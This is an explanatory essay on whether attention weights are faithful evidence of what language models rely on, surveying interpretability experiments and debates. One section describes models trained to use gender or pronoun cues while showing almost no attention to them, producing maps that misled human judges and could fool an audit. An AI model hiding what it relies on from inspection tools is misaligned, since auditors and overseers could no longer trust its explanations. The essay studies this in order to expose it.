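# Attention weights as evidence of what a language model relies on

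## What an attention weight is and what it means to rely on a token

A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. A chatbot writes its answers by using these probabilities to choose one piece after another. Most current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer combines information from different places in a text through a mechanism called attention. For each piece of text, it computes numbers called attention weights, which determine how much that piece takes from each piece before it.

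Attention weights alone do not establish what a model used to produce an answer, although people often read them that way. Suppose a model answers "Paris" and the word "France" has the largest weight. The natural conclusion is that "France" produced the answer, and that may well be true, but a word can also have the largest weight without having produced the answer.

### From text to attention weights

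The pieces of text are tokens: words or parts of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and then revises these vectors in a series of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. The layer adds both results to the vector it started from. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write this for token $i$ at layer $\ell$ as

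$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ comes from attention and $m$ from the feed-forward network. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

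The feed-forward network processes each position separately, so one token can affect another token's vector only through attention. Attention is therefore a good place to start when studying which words shaped an answer.

Each layer contains several attention units, called heads, that work in parallel. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and obtains a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value vector $v$. For token $i$ it then computes

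$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{n \le i} e^{s_{in}}}, \qquad y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$. These vectors have $d$ entries, 64 in the original transformer. Dot products tend to grow with $d$, so dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores in a range where the model can still learn. The middle formula, the softmax, turns the scores into the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 for each token $i$. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results.

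The sums stop at $i$ because of the causal mask, the rule that a token may attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Without the mask, the model could use the token it is being trained to predict. The model applies the mask by setting the score of every later token to $-\infty$, which makes that token's weight exactly 0.

Finally, the head multiplies $y_i$ by one more matrix and adds the product to the residual stream of token $i$. Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head takes information from is separate from what information it takes. The value vectors and the last matrix determine what the information is, while the queries and keys determine where it comes from, which is all that an attention weight describes.

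### Reading an attention map

The weights of one head on one input form a table, the attention map. Here is an invented one for a text of three tokens:

| Attending token | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Each row contains the weights used to compute the head's result for one token. For token 3, the bottom row gives $0.7v_1 + 0.2v_2 + 0.1v_3$. Each column contains the weights that one token receives. Token 1 receives 1, 0.8 and 0.7, while token 3 receives only 0.1, from itself.

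Much of this table has nothing to do with the text. The mask forces the three zeros. It also forces the 1 in the top row, since the first token has nothing else to attend to. Because each row must sum to 1, only three of the nine numbers are free to vary. Columns need care as well: three tokens can attend to token 1 and only one can attend to token 3, so a comparison of column totals favours early tokens from the start. (First tokens also tend to draw large weights whatever they say, a pattern known as the attention sink.)

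The weights are also relative. Adding the same number to every score in a row leaves its weights unchanged. The 0.7 in the bottom row means that token 1 matched better than tokens 2 and 3, but all three may have matched badly, since the weights in a row always sum to 1.

A real model produces one such map for every head in every layer. LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small open model, has 28 layers with 24 heads each, so it produces 672 maps for a single input. It is one of the models that *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) examines.

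### What reliance means

A model relies on a token if removing or changing the token, or blocking its influence, would change the output. This claim is counterfactual, meaning that it is about a run of the model that did not take place. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the idea to David Hume, who in 1748 described a cause as an object without which a second object would never have existed, and to David Lewis, who gave a more exact version in 1973, in which an event E causally depends on C if E would occur given C and would not occur without C.

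Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give a numerical form. The effect of token $i$ on an output $y$ is

$$\Delta_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $\ell_y$ is the score the model gives to $y$ before it converts scores into probabilities, $x$ is the input, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the same input with something that stands for absence in place of token $i$.

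It is hard to choose "something that stands for absence". One can delete the token, blank it out or replace it with another word, and each choice tests a different counterfactual. Most models have also never seen text with gaps, so part of the measured change may come from the unfamiliar input. Madsen and colleagues deal with this by training their own model, Steerling-8B, on texts with masked tokens, so that gaps are familiar to it.

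Redundancy is a harder problem. Suppose a prompt states twice that Anna lives in Oslo. Deleting either sentence leaves the answer "Oslo" unchanged, even though the answer plainly came from those sentences. The model relies on having at least one of them, but not on either one in particular. Mueller calls this overdetermination and argues that counterfactual tests systematically miss such causes. If deleting a token has no effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the token played no part.

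### Testing for reliance

Deleting a token tests its combined influence through every route in the model. To find which routes carry that influence, researchers intervene inside the model, for example by switching off one part, which is called ablation.

The smallest such part is a single link between two tokens. Geva and colleagues blocked links in the 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, using about 1,200 factual prompts for each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". They stopped the last token from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in every head across a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. In the middle-to-upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the links to the remaining words cut it by 35–45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. The models therefore relied on those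 links, but only in particular layers.

The block sets a score to $-\infty$, as the causal mask does, which also increases the other weights in the row. Blocking the link from token 3 to token 1 in the map above changes the bottom row from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to roughly (0, 0.67, 0.33). Tokens 2 and 3 now have more than three times their previous weight, so a change in the output could come from either that increase or the loss of token 1. Setting $v_1$ to zero instead leaves the other two weights unchanged, but the weights that still contribute add up to only 0.3. A control helps identify the cause. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) tests heads that seem to connect an item with the cultural identity it belongs to. It blocks the link between the item and that identity, then separately blocks the link between the item and an unrelated identity. If the link matters for the reason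 proposed, only the first block should weaken the association.

One can also ablate a whole head by replacing its output with zeros or with its average output over many texts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside the model.

They generally prefer a third option, patching, which replaces an internal vector with the one the same component produced on another input. For example, one can run the prompt "The Louvre is in" and save a head's output, then run "The Colosseum is in" with the saved output in place of the head's own, and measure how far the scores shift from "Rome" to "Paris". The prompts differ only in the landmark, so the result isolates what the head does with the landmark, whereas ablating the head would disrupt everything it does.

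A claim that a model relies on something is incomplete unless it names the intervention used to test it, because different interventions can give different answers. Even the two directions of patching can disagree. Suppose a correct answer needs both head A and head B. Inserting a wrong vector at either head breaks the answer, so both look necessary, but restoring the right vector at only one head in an otherwise wrong run achieves nothing, so neither looks sufficient. If either head is enough by itself, both look sufficient and neither looks necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this kind of redundancy in transformers, where "backup" heads take over when researchers ablate another head. They cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 0.7 of the lost effect, so the experimenter would see only 0.3. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026)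 proves that, in an idealised model, patching any one of several components flips the decision, while ablating any one of them never does.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An attention map presented as the reason for an answer is an explanation, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities an explanation can have. It is faithful if it matches what determined the output, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, for instance one shown to a judge who is weighing a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

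They also argue that human approval cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Usefulness cannot measure faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions even though they would not be faithful.

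What remains is to treat the highlighted words as a claim and test it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets in which people marked the words that support each answer, define two measures for this. Let $m(x)$ be the probability a model gives to its answer on input $x$, and let $r$ be the words the explanation ranks highest. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

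Comprehensiveness measures how much the probability of the model's answer drops when the words the explanation ranked high are removed, and a large drop is a good sign. Sufficiency measures the drop when only those words are kept, so a small drop is good. If a model gives the answer "Forest" a probability of 0.9, and this falls to 0.3 without the highlighted words and to 0.85 with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.05, which are both good scores. Removing the words as a group also detects some of the redundancy that deleting one word at a time misses, provided the explanation ranked all the redundant words high.

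DeYoung and colleagues applied both measures to text classifiers with one attention layer near the output. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, the attention weights agreed with the human markings better than the three other rankings did, including a random one. But the weights' comprehensiveness was 0.036, barely above the random ranking's 0.029. Attention beat the random ranking on six of the seven datasets, mostly by small margins, but on all seven it scored below LIME, a method that ranks words by altering the input and observing the output. Tests that remove words favor LIME, so the size of the gap should be interpreted with some caution. These results also come from classifiers rather than models that generate text. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, apply both measures to current language models by setting value vectors to zero and recording how much worse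 the model predicts the text.

Tests of this kind measure faithfulness only indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes them as proxies that make different assumptions and whose results can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg had already urged their field to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

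### From a weight to a claim of reliance

An attention weight is a number the model computes as it processes its input, whereas the model relies on a token if its output would have been different had the token been different. A weight of 0.7 on token 1 means that one head multiplied the value vector $v_1$ by 0.7. Concluding that the model relied on token 1 also requires assuming that $v_1$ was not negligible, that the other heads did not cancel it, that later layers used the result, and that the vector at position 1 still carried information about token 1. Any of these assumptions can be false. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) uses the term "attention interpretability assumption" for inferring reliance from weights without establishing them. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, observe that early work made this assumption but rarely stated it.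 Researchers have disputed it since 2019.

Attention weights are appealing as evidence partly because maps of them look like a record of someone reading. Vaswani and colleagues themselves suggested that attention might make models more interpretable, and noted that many heads seemed to follow the grammar and meaning of a sentence. The weights also take little extra computation to obtain, which *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) gives as a reason why attention-based methods are easy to apply. The model computes them on every run, whereas testing each token of a 1,000-token prompt by deletion takes 1,000 more runs.

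Not every run of a model stores its attention weights. *Attention backends*, a documentation page for a widely used Hugging Face software library, explains that basic attention stores the full table of weights in memory, while optimised versions perform the same computation with less memory traffic. One optimised version, FlashAttention, stores only the product of the weights and value vectors, not the weights themselves. *OrigaMI* (2026), a system for running models with interpretability tools attached, needed a modified FlashAttention to extract the weights, and it exports only those above a chosen threshold.

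Large weights can still be a useful clue. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) looks for "pivot words", which distort a model's prediction, by leaving out one word at a time. Across five benchmarks, these words received between 1.7 and 4.1 times the average attention in Qwen-3.5-4B, and the other words received at most 0.75 times. But suppressing the words with the most attention worked poorly as a remedy. The deletions were needed to tell which of the heavily weighted words distorted the prediction.

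## Changing the weights and watching the output

Researchers can test whether attention weights matter to an answer by changing them and seeing whether the answer changes. Kadem and Zheng argue that looking at weights without changing them cannot establish what caused an output. In 2019 several groups began changing weights systematically, and their results started a dispute over whether attention explains anything.

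The dispute belongs to an earlier generation of models, and most of its experiments used small recurrent classifiers. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and carries a running memory along. The usual version in these experiments, the BiLSTM, reads in both directions, so its vector for each word (the hidden state $h_t$) already contains information about the surrounding words. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight $\alpha_t$, and the model computes its prediction as

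$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

where $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. Each text has one row of weights, and only this last step lies between the weights and the prediction. That is a far simpler case than the 672 maps of a small LLaMA model.

### Comparing weights with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and very different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both expectations on seven two-way classification tasks (including the sentiment of film reviews, the topic of news articles and diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries), on question answering, and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

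They used two other measures of importance. Leave-one-out importance is the change in the output after deleting one word. The gradient measures how strongly the output would respond to a very small change in the input at that word. For each text they ranked the words by weight and by each measure, then computed Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and around 0 if they are unrelated. These are the averages for some of the tasks:

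| Task | Weights and gradient, BiLSTM | Weights and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Weights and gradient, simple encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews (negative) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroup posts (baseball) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Discharge summaries (no diabetes) | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions that need two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

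A $\tau$ of 0.37 means that the two rankings agree on a little over two thirds of word pairs, compared with half by chance. No task's average exceeded 0.47 with the BiLSTM. Agreement was much better in the last column, which comes from a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM's hidden states caused the difference. The hidden state at the word "waste" mixes information from "waste" and its surroundings, but a heat map displays the weight on that state as a weight on "waste".

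Jain and Wallace admit that how much agreement to demand is subjective, and that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are a definitive measure of what a model relies on. Kendall's $\tau$ also counts every pair of words, so noise among the many words that hardly matter could lower it. They answer that such noise should equally lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. In most tasks, those two measures agreed with each other better than either agreed with the weights, by 0.2 or more on average. They leave open whether the weights might still agree well on the few most important words, which are the ones people look at in a heat map.

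Jain and Wallace's test of the second expectation became more famous. They kept the hidden states fixed and replaced only the attention weights. For a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the model put a large weight on "waste" and gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. They found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and produced the same probability. Shuffling the weights at random among the words changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

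To find such alternatives, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 when two sets of weights are identical and about 0.69, its maximum, when the weight in each set falls on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights with a JSD close to that maximum. It also found very different alternatives for many texts whose original weights were concentrated on one word.

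Summaries that the model classified as showing diabetes were an exception. Changing the attention weights on these summaries did alter the prediction, and the weights agreed more closely with gradients and leave-one-out scores. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words in these summaries indicate the diagnosis almost by themselves, so the model can't get the same evidence from other words.

### Removing weights until the decision changes

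When attention weights agree poorly with the effects of deleting words, the cause could be the hidden states rather than the attention layer. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, therefore tested only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that the attention layer combines, regardless of which words those vectors represent. Their models classified questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten possible classes.

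The first test was to set the largest weight to zero, rescale the rest to sum to 1, and compare the effect with that of zeroing a randomly chosen weight. The largest weight nearly always had the bigger effect, which is some evidence that attention weights reflect what the model relies on. But the effect was often tiny, even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4. In a model that attends over sentences, usually ten or fewer per text, zeroing the largest weight changed the predicted class in only about 9 to 14% of texts.

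Redundancy explains part of this. A question about sports may mention sports in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it. So Serrano and Smith also removed weights cumulatively, starting with the largest, until the predicted class changed. If a ranking is good, the class should change after few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a random one, a ranking by gradient (how strongly the decision responds to each weight), and a ranking by gradient times weight.

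Removing the largest attention weights first usually changed the predicted class after fewer removals than removing weights in random order, but often took more removals than ranking them by gradient. In 10 of the 16 models whose encoder mixes information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention on more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Surprisingly, in models that attend over hundreds of words, the predicted class often changed only after every large weight and many small ones had been removed.

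The type of encoder mattered here as well. When each vector drew only on two neighbouring words to either side, the predicted class changed after fewer removals than with a recurrent encoder. With no encoder, it changed after far fewer still, and the weights ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. Jain and Wallace found the same pattern with their simple encoder. Weights are a better guide to which words a model relies on when the vectors they multiply do not yet contain information from other words.

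Serrano and Smith rescale the remaining weights after each removal. This enlarges those weights, as blocking a link does, but they chose it because a shrunken sum would be unlike anything the model had processed in training. They also warn that checking whether the predicted class changes is too coarse a test for language modelling, where almost any intervention might change the most likely next word. They conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

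### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the low correlations but criticized the search for alternative weights. Their main objection is that the component that computes attention weights is trained together with the rest of the model, and each part depends on the others. Jain and Wallace replaced that component's output directly, separately for each text, so no model produced the alternative weights. The search was also loosely constrained, because an average film review in their data has 179 tokens, which gives 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve.

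Their other objection is that attention offers "an" explanation, not "the" explanation. A second explanation that leads to the same prediction does not make the first one false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then proposed four tests and ran them on recurrent classifiers for six of the original datasets. The simplest test replaces the learned weights with equal ones and trains the model again. If performance hardly drops, the task doesn't need attention, and its attention weights are a poor place to look for explanations. The F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anemia. On two news tasks it fell by less than 0.01, and they excluded those tasks from the rest of the study. They kept the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of short sentences from film reviews, as a borderline case, although its score also fell by only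 0.009.

"Attention is not not Explanation" also measures how much attention weights vary by chance, by comparing eight copies of the model trained from different random starting points. On SST, the copies had similar weights. For patients without diabetes, the weights differed a good deal between copies, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients look less remarkable.

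The remaining two tests belong together. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model, an adversary, to imitate the original model's predictions while producing different weights. For each text it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original. TVD, the total variation distance, is the difference between their predictions, KL measures the difference between their weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts. This adversary must produce its maps from its own parameters and cannot adjust them text by text. It still succeeded to a considerable extent. On the film reviews, one adversary had an F1 score of 0.906 against the original's 0.902, and its predictions differed from the original's by 0.014 on average, yet its weights had an average JSD of 0.405. Different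 maps with the same predictions are therefore not just a product of overwriting weights by hand, although getting close to the maximum JSD cost more accuracy than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested.

The last test asks whether a map is useful outside its own model. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a classifier that sees each word in isolation, and imposed weights on it from outside. Its F1 scores were:

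| Weights imposed | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | Film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple classifier did better with the original model's weights than with weights it learned itself. With the adversary's weights, it did worse than with equal weights on SST and the film reviews. On diabetes, the adversary's weights beat equal weights but fell far short of the original's, and on anemia they did as well as the original's. On the film reviews, the adversary's own predictions scored 0.905, as well as the original model's, but the simple classifier scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights. So the two sets of weights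 are not interchangeable, and the original model's weights do contain information about which words are useful.

The test shows that the weights mark words that are useful for the task, but not that the recurrent model relied on those words, since its hidden states could have carried the same evidence at other positions. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation, and that the adversaries should concern anyone looking for a single faithful one. AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), a plain-language account of the work, ends by cautioning against a one-size-fits-all stance and recommends running the tests for each task.

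### Does a rival map refute the actual one?

The argument against attention as explanation can be put in three lines:

1. If a map faithfully explains an output, a very different map would have given a different output.
2. For many texts, a very different map gives almost the same output.
3. So for many texts, the map does not faithfully explain the output.

One reply to line 2 is that no model ever produced the rival maps. The trained adversaries weaken this reply because they did produce such maps. But an adversary is a different model, so its map may describe the adversary while the original's map describes the original. Similarly, two people can add a column of figures in different orders, reach the same total, and each describe accurately how they did it. The adversaries do show that a model's predictions do not determine its map.

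The reply that attention gives "an" explanation is a good objection to line 1. In the prompt that states twice that Anna lives in Oslo, a head could copy the city from either sentence and the answer would be the same. A map with its weight on the first sentence would correctly record where the head got the city, even though a map with its weight on the second would have led to the same answer. Line 1 is therefore false as a general rule. Jain and Wallace had already conceded that weights might provide a sufficient explanation but not an exhaustive one, though they would prefer a model to highlight every plausible explanation.

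This defence works only if the rival map gives high weight to other words that also support the answer, and "was" does not support a negative review in the way that "waste" does. If shuffling the weights at random changes the output by only 0.006, almost any map would have produced nearly the same output, so the particular weights cannot be even part of the reason for the prediction. The most likely explanation is that the recurrent encoder had already spread the evidence over most of the hidden states, so it hardly mattered which of them the attention layer weighted most.

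The strength of the evidence from an alternative set of attention weights depends on how the set was found. A single alternative found by searching over 179 adjustable numbers shows little, because many different weightings of the same vectors can add up to the same result. If the output stays the same when the weights are randomly shuffled, that is strong evidence that it doesn't depend on them. Both sides nearly agree on this, since Wiegreffe and Pinter discarded the tasks where their own test with equal weights showed that the choice of weights made no difference.

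In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten draw on the philosophy of science to argue that attention layers over text cannot provide causal explanations at all. As Bastings and Filippova summarise the argument, a causal explanation requires a "surgical" intervention that changes only one variable, and nobody can change attention that way. This seems too strong, since Jain and Wallace did change the weights while holding the hidden states fixed. However, the trained model would never compute the resulting combination of states and weights, so the outcome is hard to interpret, though not meaningless.

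Naim and Asher (2024) argue in *On explaining with attention matrices* that the formal arguments against attention as explanation are incorrect. They isolate the part of an attention matrix that has an effect, which they call efficient attention, and report that it gives minimally necessary and sufficient conditions for predicting the output in tasks that require context. Their defence covers only this part, not the raw weights that people usually plot.

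### Models that hide what they use

The question of rival maps does not arise if a model's own map is misleading. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to use certain words while giving them almost no weight. They marked the words to hide with a vector $m$, which has a 1 for each such word and a 0 for every other, and added a penalty to the training objective:

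$$R = -\lambda \log(1 - \alpha^{T} m)$$

Here $\alpha^{T} m$ is the total weight on the marked words. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is about 2.3 if those words have 90% of the weight and 0.01 if they have 1%. The objective does not penalize the model for using the words in some other way.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Pruthi and colleagues removed some of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the data, so that gender became a useful clue, and then penalised models for putting attention weight on words such as "she" and "Mr." One of the models was BERT, a transformer that reads a text in both directions. The penalty cut the share of BERT's attention on the gender words from 13.9% to 0.01%, but its accuracy stayed at 97.2%. A model trained on biographies without gender words reached only 95.0%, so the penalised model was evidently still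 using them. In a task where only pronouns gave the right answer reliably, the penalty cut BERT's attention to the pronouns from 80.8% to less than 0.001%, and its accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.9%. Without pronouns, its accuracy was 72.8%.

The method did not always work. On a sentiment task, the simplest model's accuracy fell from 70.7% to 48.4%, which is no better than guessing, as its attention weight was reduced. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the model had too few parameters to lower the weight and stay accurate.

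They also tested whether the manipulated maps fool people. Three graduate students looked at biographies with the words highlighted by attention weight and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said yes for 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and for none with manipulated attention, although both models relied on gender. The students also rated how well the highlighted words captured the reasons for the predictions, giving the ordinary maps 3.00 out of 4 and the manipulated ones 2.67. Maps from an adversarial model built with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method scored only 1.00, because that model tended to put all its weight on one uninformative word. Three people is a very small sample, but they agreed with each other almost perfectly.

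Pruthi and colleagues then investigated how information about the pronouns still reached the output. In the BiLSTM, this information moves into the hidden states of neighbouring words before the attention layer. When they set the weights on all pronouns to exactly zero in the trained model, it still classified over 99% of the texts correctly. A model without a recurrent encoder cannot move information between words this way, and the same change reduced its accuracy to about 50%. Training had instead made its pronoun vectors much longer, so that even a small weight on them affected the output.

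These models show that a model can rely heavily on a word while giving it a small attention weight. They do not show how often this happens in ordinary training, which has no attention penalty. The possibility alone is a problem for audits, because a company asked to show that its hiring model ignores gender could present an attention map that seems to confirm this even if the model relies on gender. Information about the word passes mainly through neighbouring hidden states, and this route exists in any recurrent model, whether or not anyone meant to use it.

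The same work also included translation from English to German, where attention matters more than in classification. Giving every source word the same weight lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 24.4 to 18.5. But a manipulated model still scored 23.7 when its weight on the words it was translating fell from 20.6% to 7.0%. Reducing that weight to 1.1% lowered the score to 20.6 BLEU.

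### Why not use a saliency method?

By 2020, researchers had developed several ways to test attention and proposed some ways to repair it. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) asked why anyone would want to use attention to explain a model's predictions. They observed that people who read attention maps usually want to know which input words mattered most for a prediction, and are usually developers who need a faithful answer. Researchers had already designed saliency methods for that purpose.

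One such method, gradient times input, scores word $i$ as

$$\nabla_{x_i} f_c(x) \cdot x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the word's input vector and $f_c$ the model's output for class $c$. The gradient alone says how sensitive the output is to the word, and multiplying by $x_i$ estimates how much the word as it stands pushed the output up or down. Another method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a series of inputs between a blank text and the real one, because the gradient at a single point can be close to zero even for an important word. Leave-one-out scores are a form of saliency as well, known as occlusion. All of them follow the computation from the input words to the final output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle, where the vectors may already contain information from other words.

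Convenience is a weak argument for attention too, because a gradient takes only one line of code and one backward pass through the model. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers evaluate attention by comparing it with gradients, when they could use the gradients directly.

They also list weaknesses of saliency methods. Occlusion, like any deletion, gives the model unfamiliar input. Some methods have given unreliable results, and a single score per word cannot describe how words work together. Their argument is limited to using attention as a faithful explanation of what a model relies on. They consider attention's role inside a model worth studying, and they mention an experiment in which attention maps trained on human markings helped people finish a task faster, a use that did not depend on faithfulness.

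Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out mathematically how the two kinds of explanation differ. They analysed a transformer with one layer, which classifies a text by the sign of its output. With a single head, the output is $f(x) = W_\ell \sum_t \alpha_t v_t$, where $v_t$ is the value vector of word $t$ and $W_\ell$ is the final layer. The gradient with respect to the word's input vector $e_t$ is then

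$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t \Big[ W_v^{T} W_\ell^{T} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_\ell \Big(v_t - \sum_s \alpha_s v_s\Big) W_k^{T} q \Big]$$

where $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys, and $q$ is the query. The weight $\alpha_t$ multiplies the whole expression, which helps to explain why weights and gradients correlate in simple models. But the bracket contains the final layer and the value vectors, neither of which appears in an attention map, and its entries can be negative.

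For LIME, which replaces words with a placeholder and fits a simple model to the results, they proved that the score of word $t$ in a long text is approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\, W_\ell\,(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha_{h,t} v_{h,t})$$

where $h$ marks the placeholder at the same position. If $W_\ell v_t = 0$, the final layer discards whatever the word supplied, and $\alpha_t$ drops out of the score however large it is. If $W_\ell v_t$ is negative, a larger weight pushes the prediction further down. A map of weights shows neither, because a weight is never negative. In one of their examples, on a sentiment classifier, every method marked "questionable" as important, but only LIME and gradient times input showed that it counted against a positive verdict. The attention weights ranked "popular" highest, and no other method did.

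Lopardo and colleagues conclude that saliency methods give more useful insight than attention weights alone. Their theorems hold for one layer without the additional non-linear steps of a full transformer. The LIME result also assumes that no word occurs twice, although it matched experiments on ordinary texts well. Errors in such approximations could accumulate over many layers. The analysis is still informative about attention maps, since there is no reason to expect a weight that misleads in a one-layer model to become more reliable when layers are added.

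### Changing weights in models that generate text

Today's language models are decoders, transformers that predict the next token under a causal mask, and their output is one of many thousands of tokens instead of one of two classes. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, a paper from July 2026, extends the dispute to four of these models. It tests the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks act as relays that help a model retain its context. If they do so through attention, increasing the attention weight on them should help.

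The intervention adds a constant to the score of every such token before the softmax, in all heads and layers at once:

$$\alpha'_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\big(s_{ij} + B_j\big), \qquad B_j = \delta \text{ for function tokens, } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

This avoids one of the faults in the 2019 experiments, because later layers can respond to the change and compute their own weights from it. The paper also checks that the weights moved before it interprets the results. At the largest setting, $\delta = 2$, the average weight on function tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The effects below are in percentage points of degradation, the loss that comes with distance, with a plus sign for improvement:

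| Model | Random seeds | Effect of the bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant effect (+0.33 at best) |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant effect |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Harm, up to −5.03 |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Mixed: +2.82 at 15 tokens, −1.53 at 40, about zero overall |

OPT-1.3B is the most instructive of the four because another experiment in the same paper suggests that it relies on prepositions. Replacing the prepositions in the 50 tokens before a target word lowered the word's probability by 0.094, while replacing the same number of random content words lowered it by 0.063. But putting extra attention weight on function tokens brought no overall gain. The paper's interpretation is that these tokens matter because of the information their vectors have accumulated, and that the average weight on them is "largely descriptive".

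The evidence for this is thin in places. All four models have fewer than 3.5 billion parameters, and none has had the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Each LLaMA result comes from two random seeds, and the paper calls the harm in the 3B model preliminary. The paper confirmed the shift in weight only at a distance of five tokens, but many of the null results are at distances of 40 to 90. At those distances the bias may not have moved much weight, for example because the first token absorbed it.

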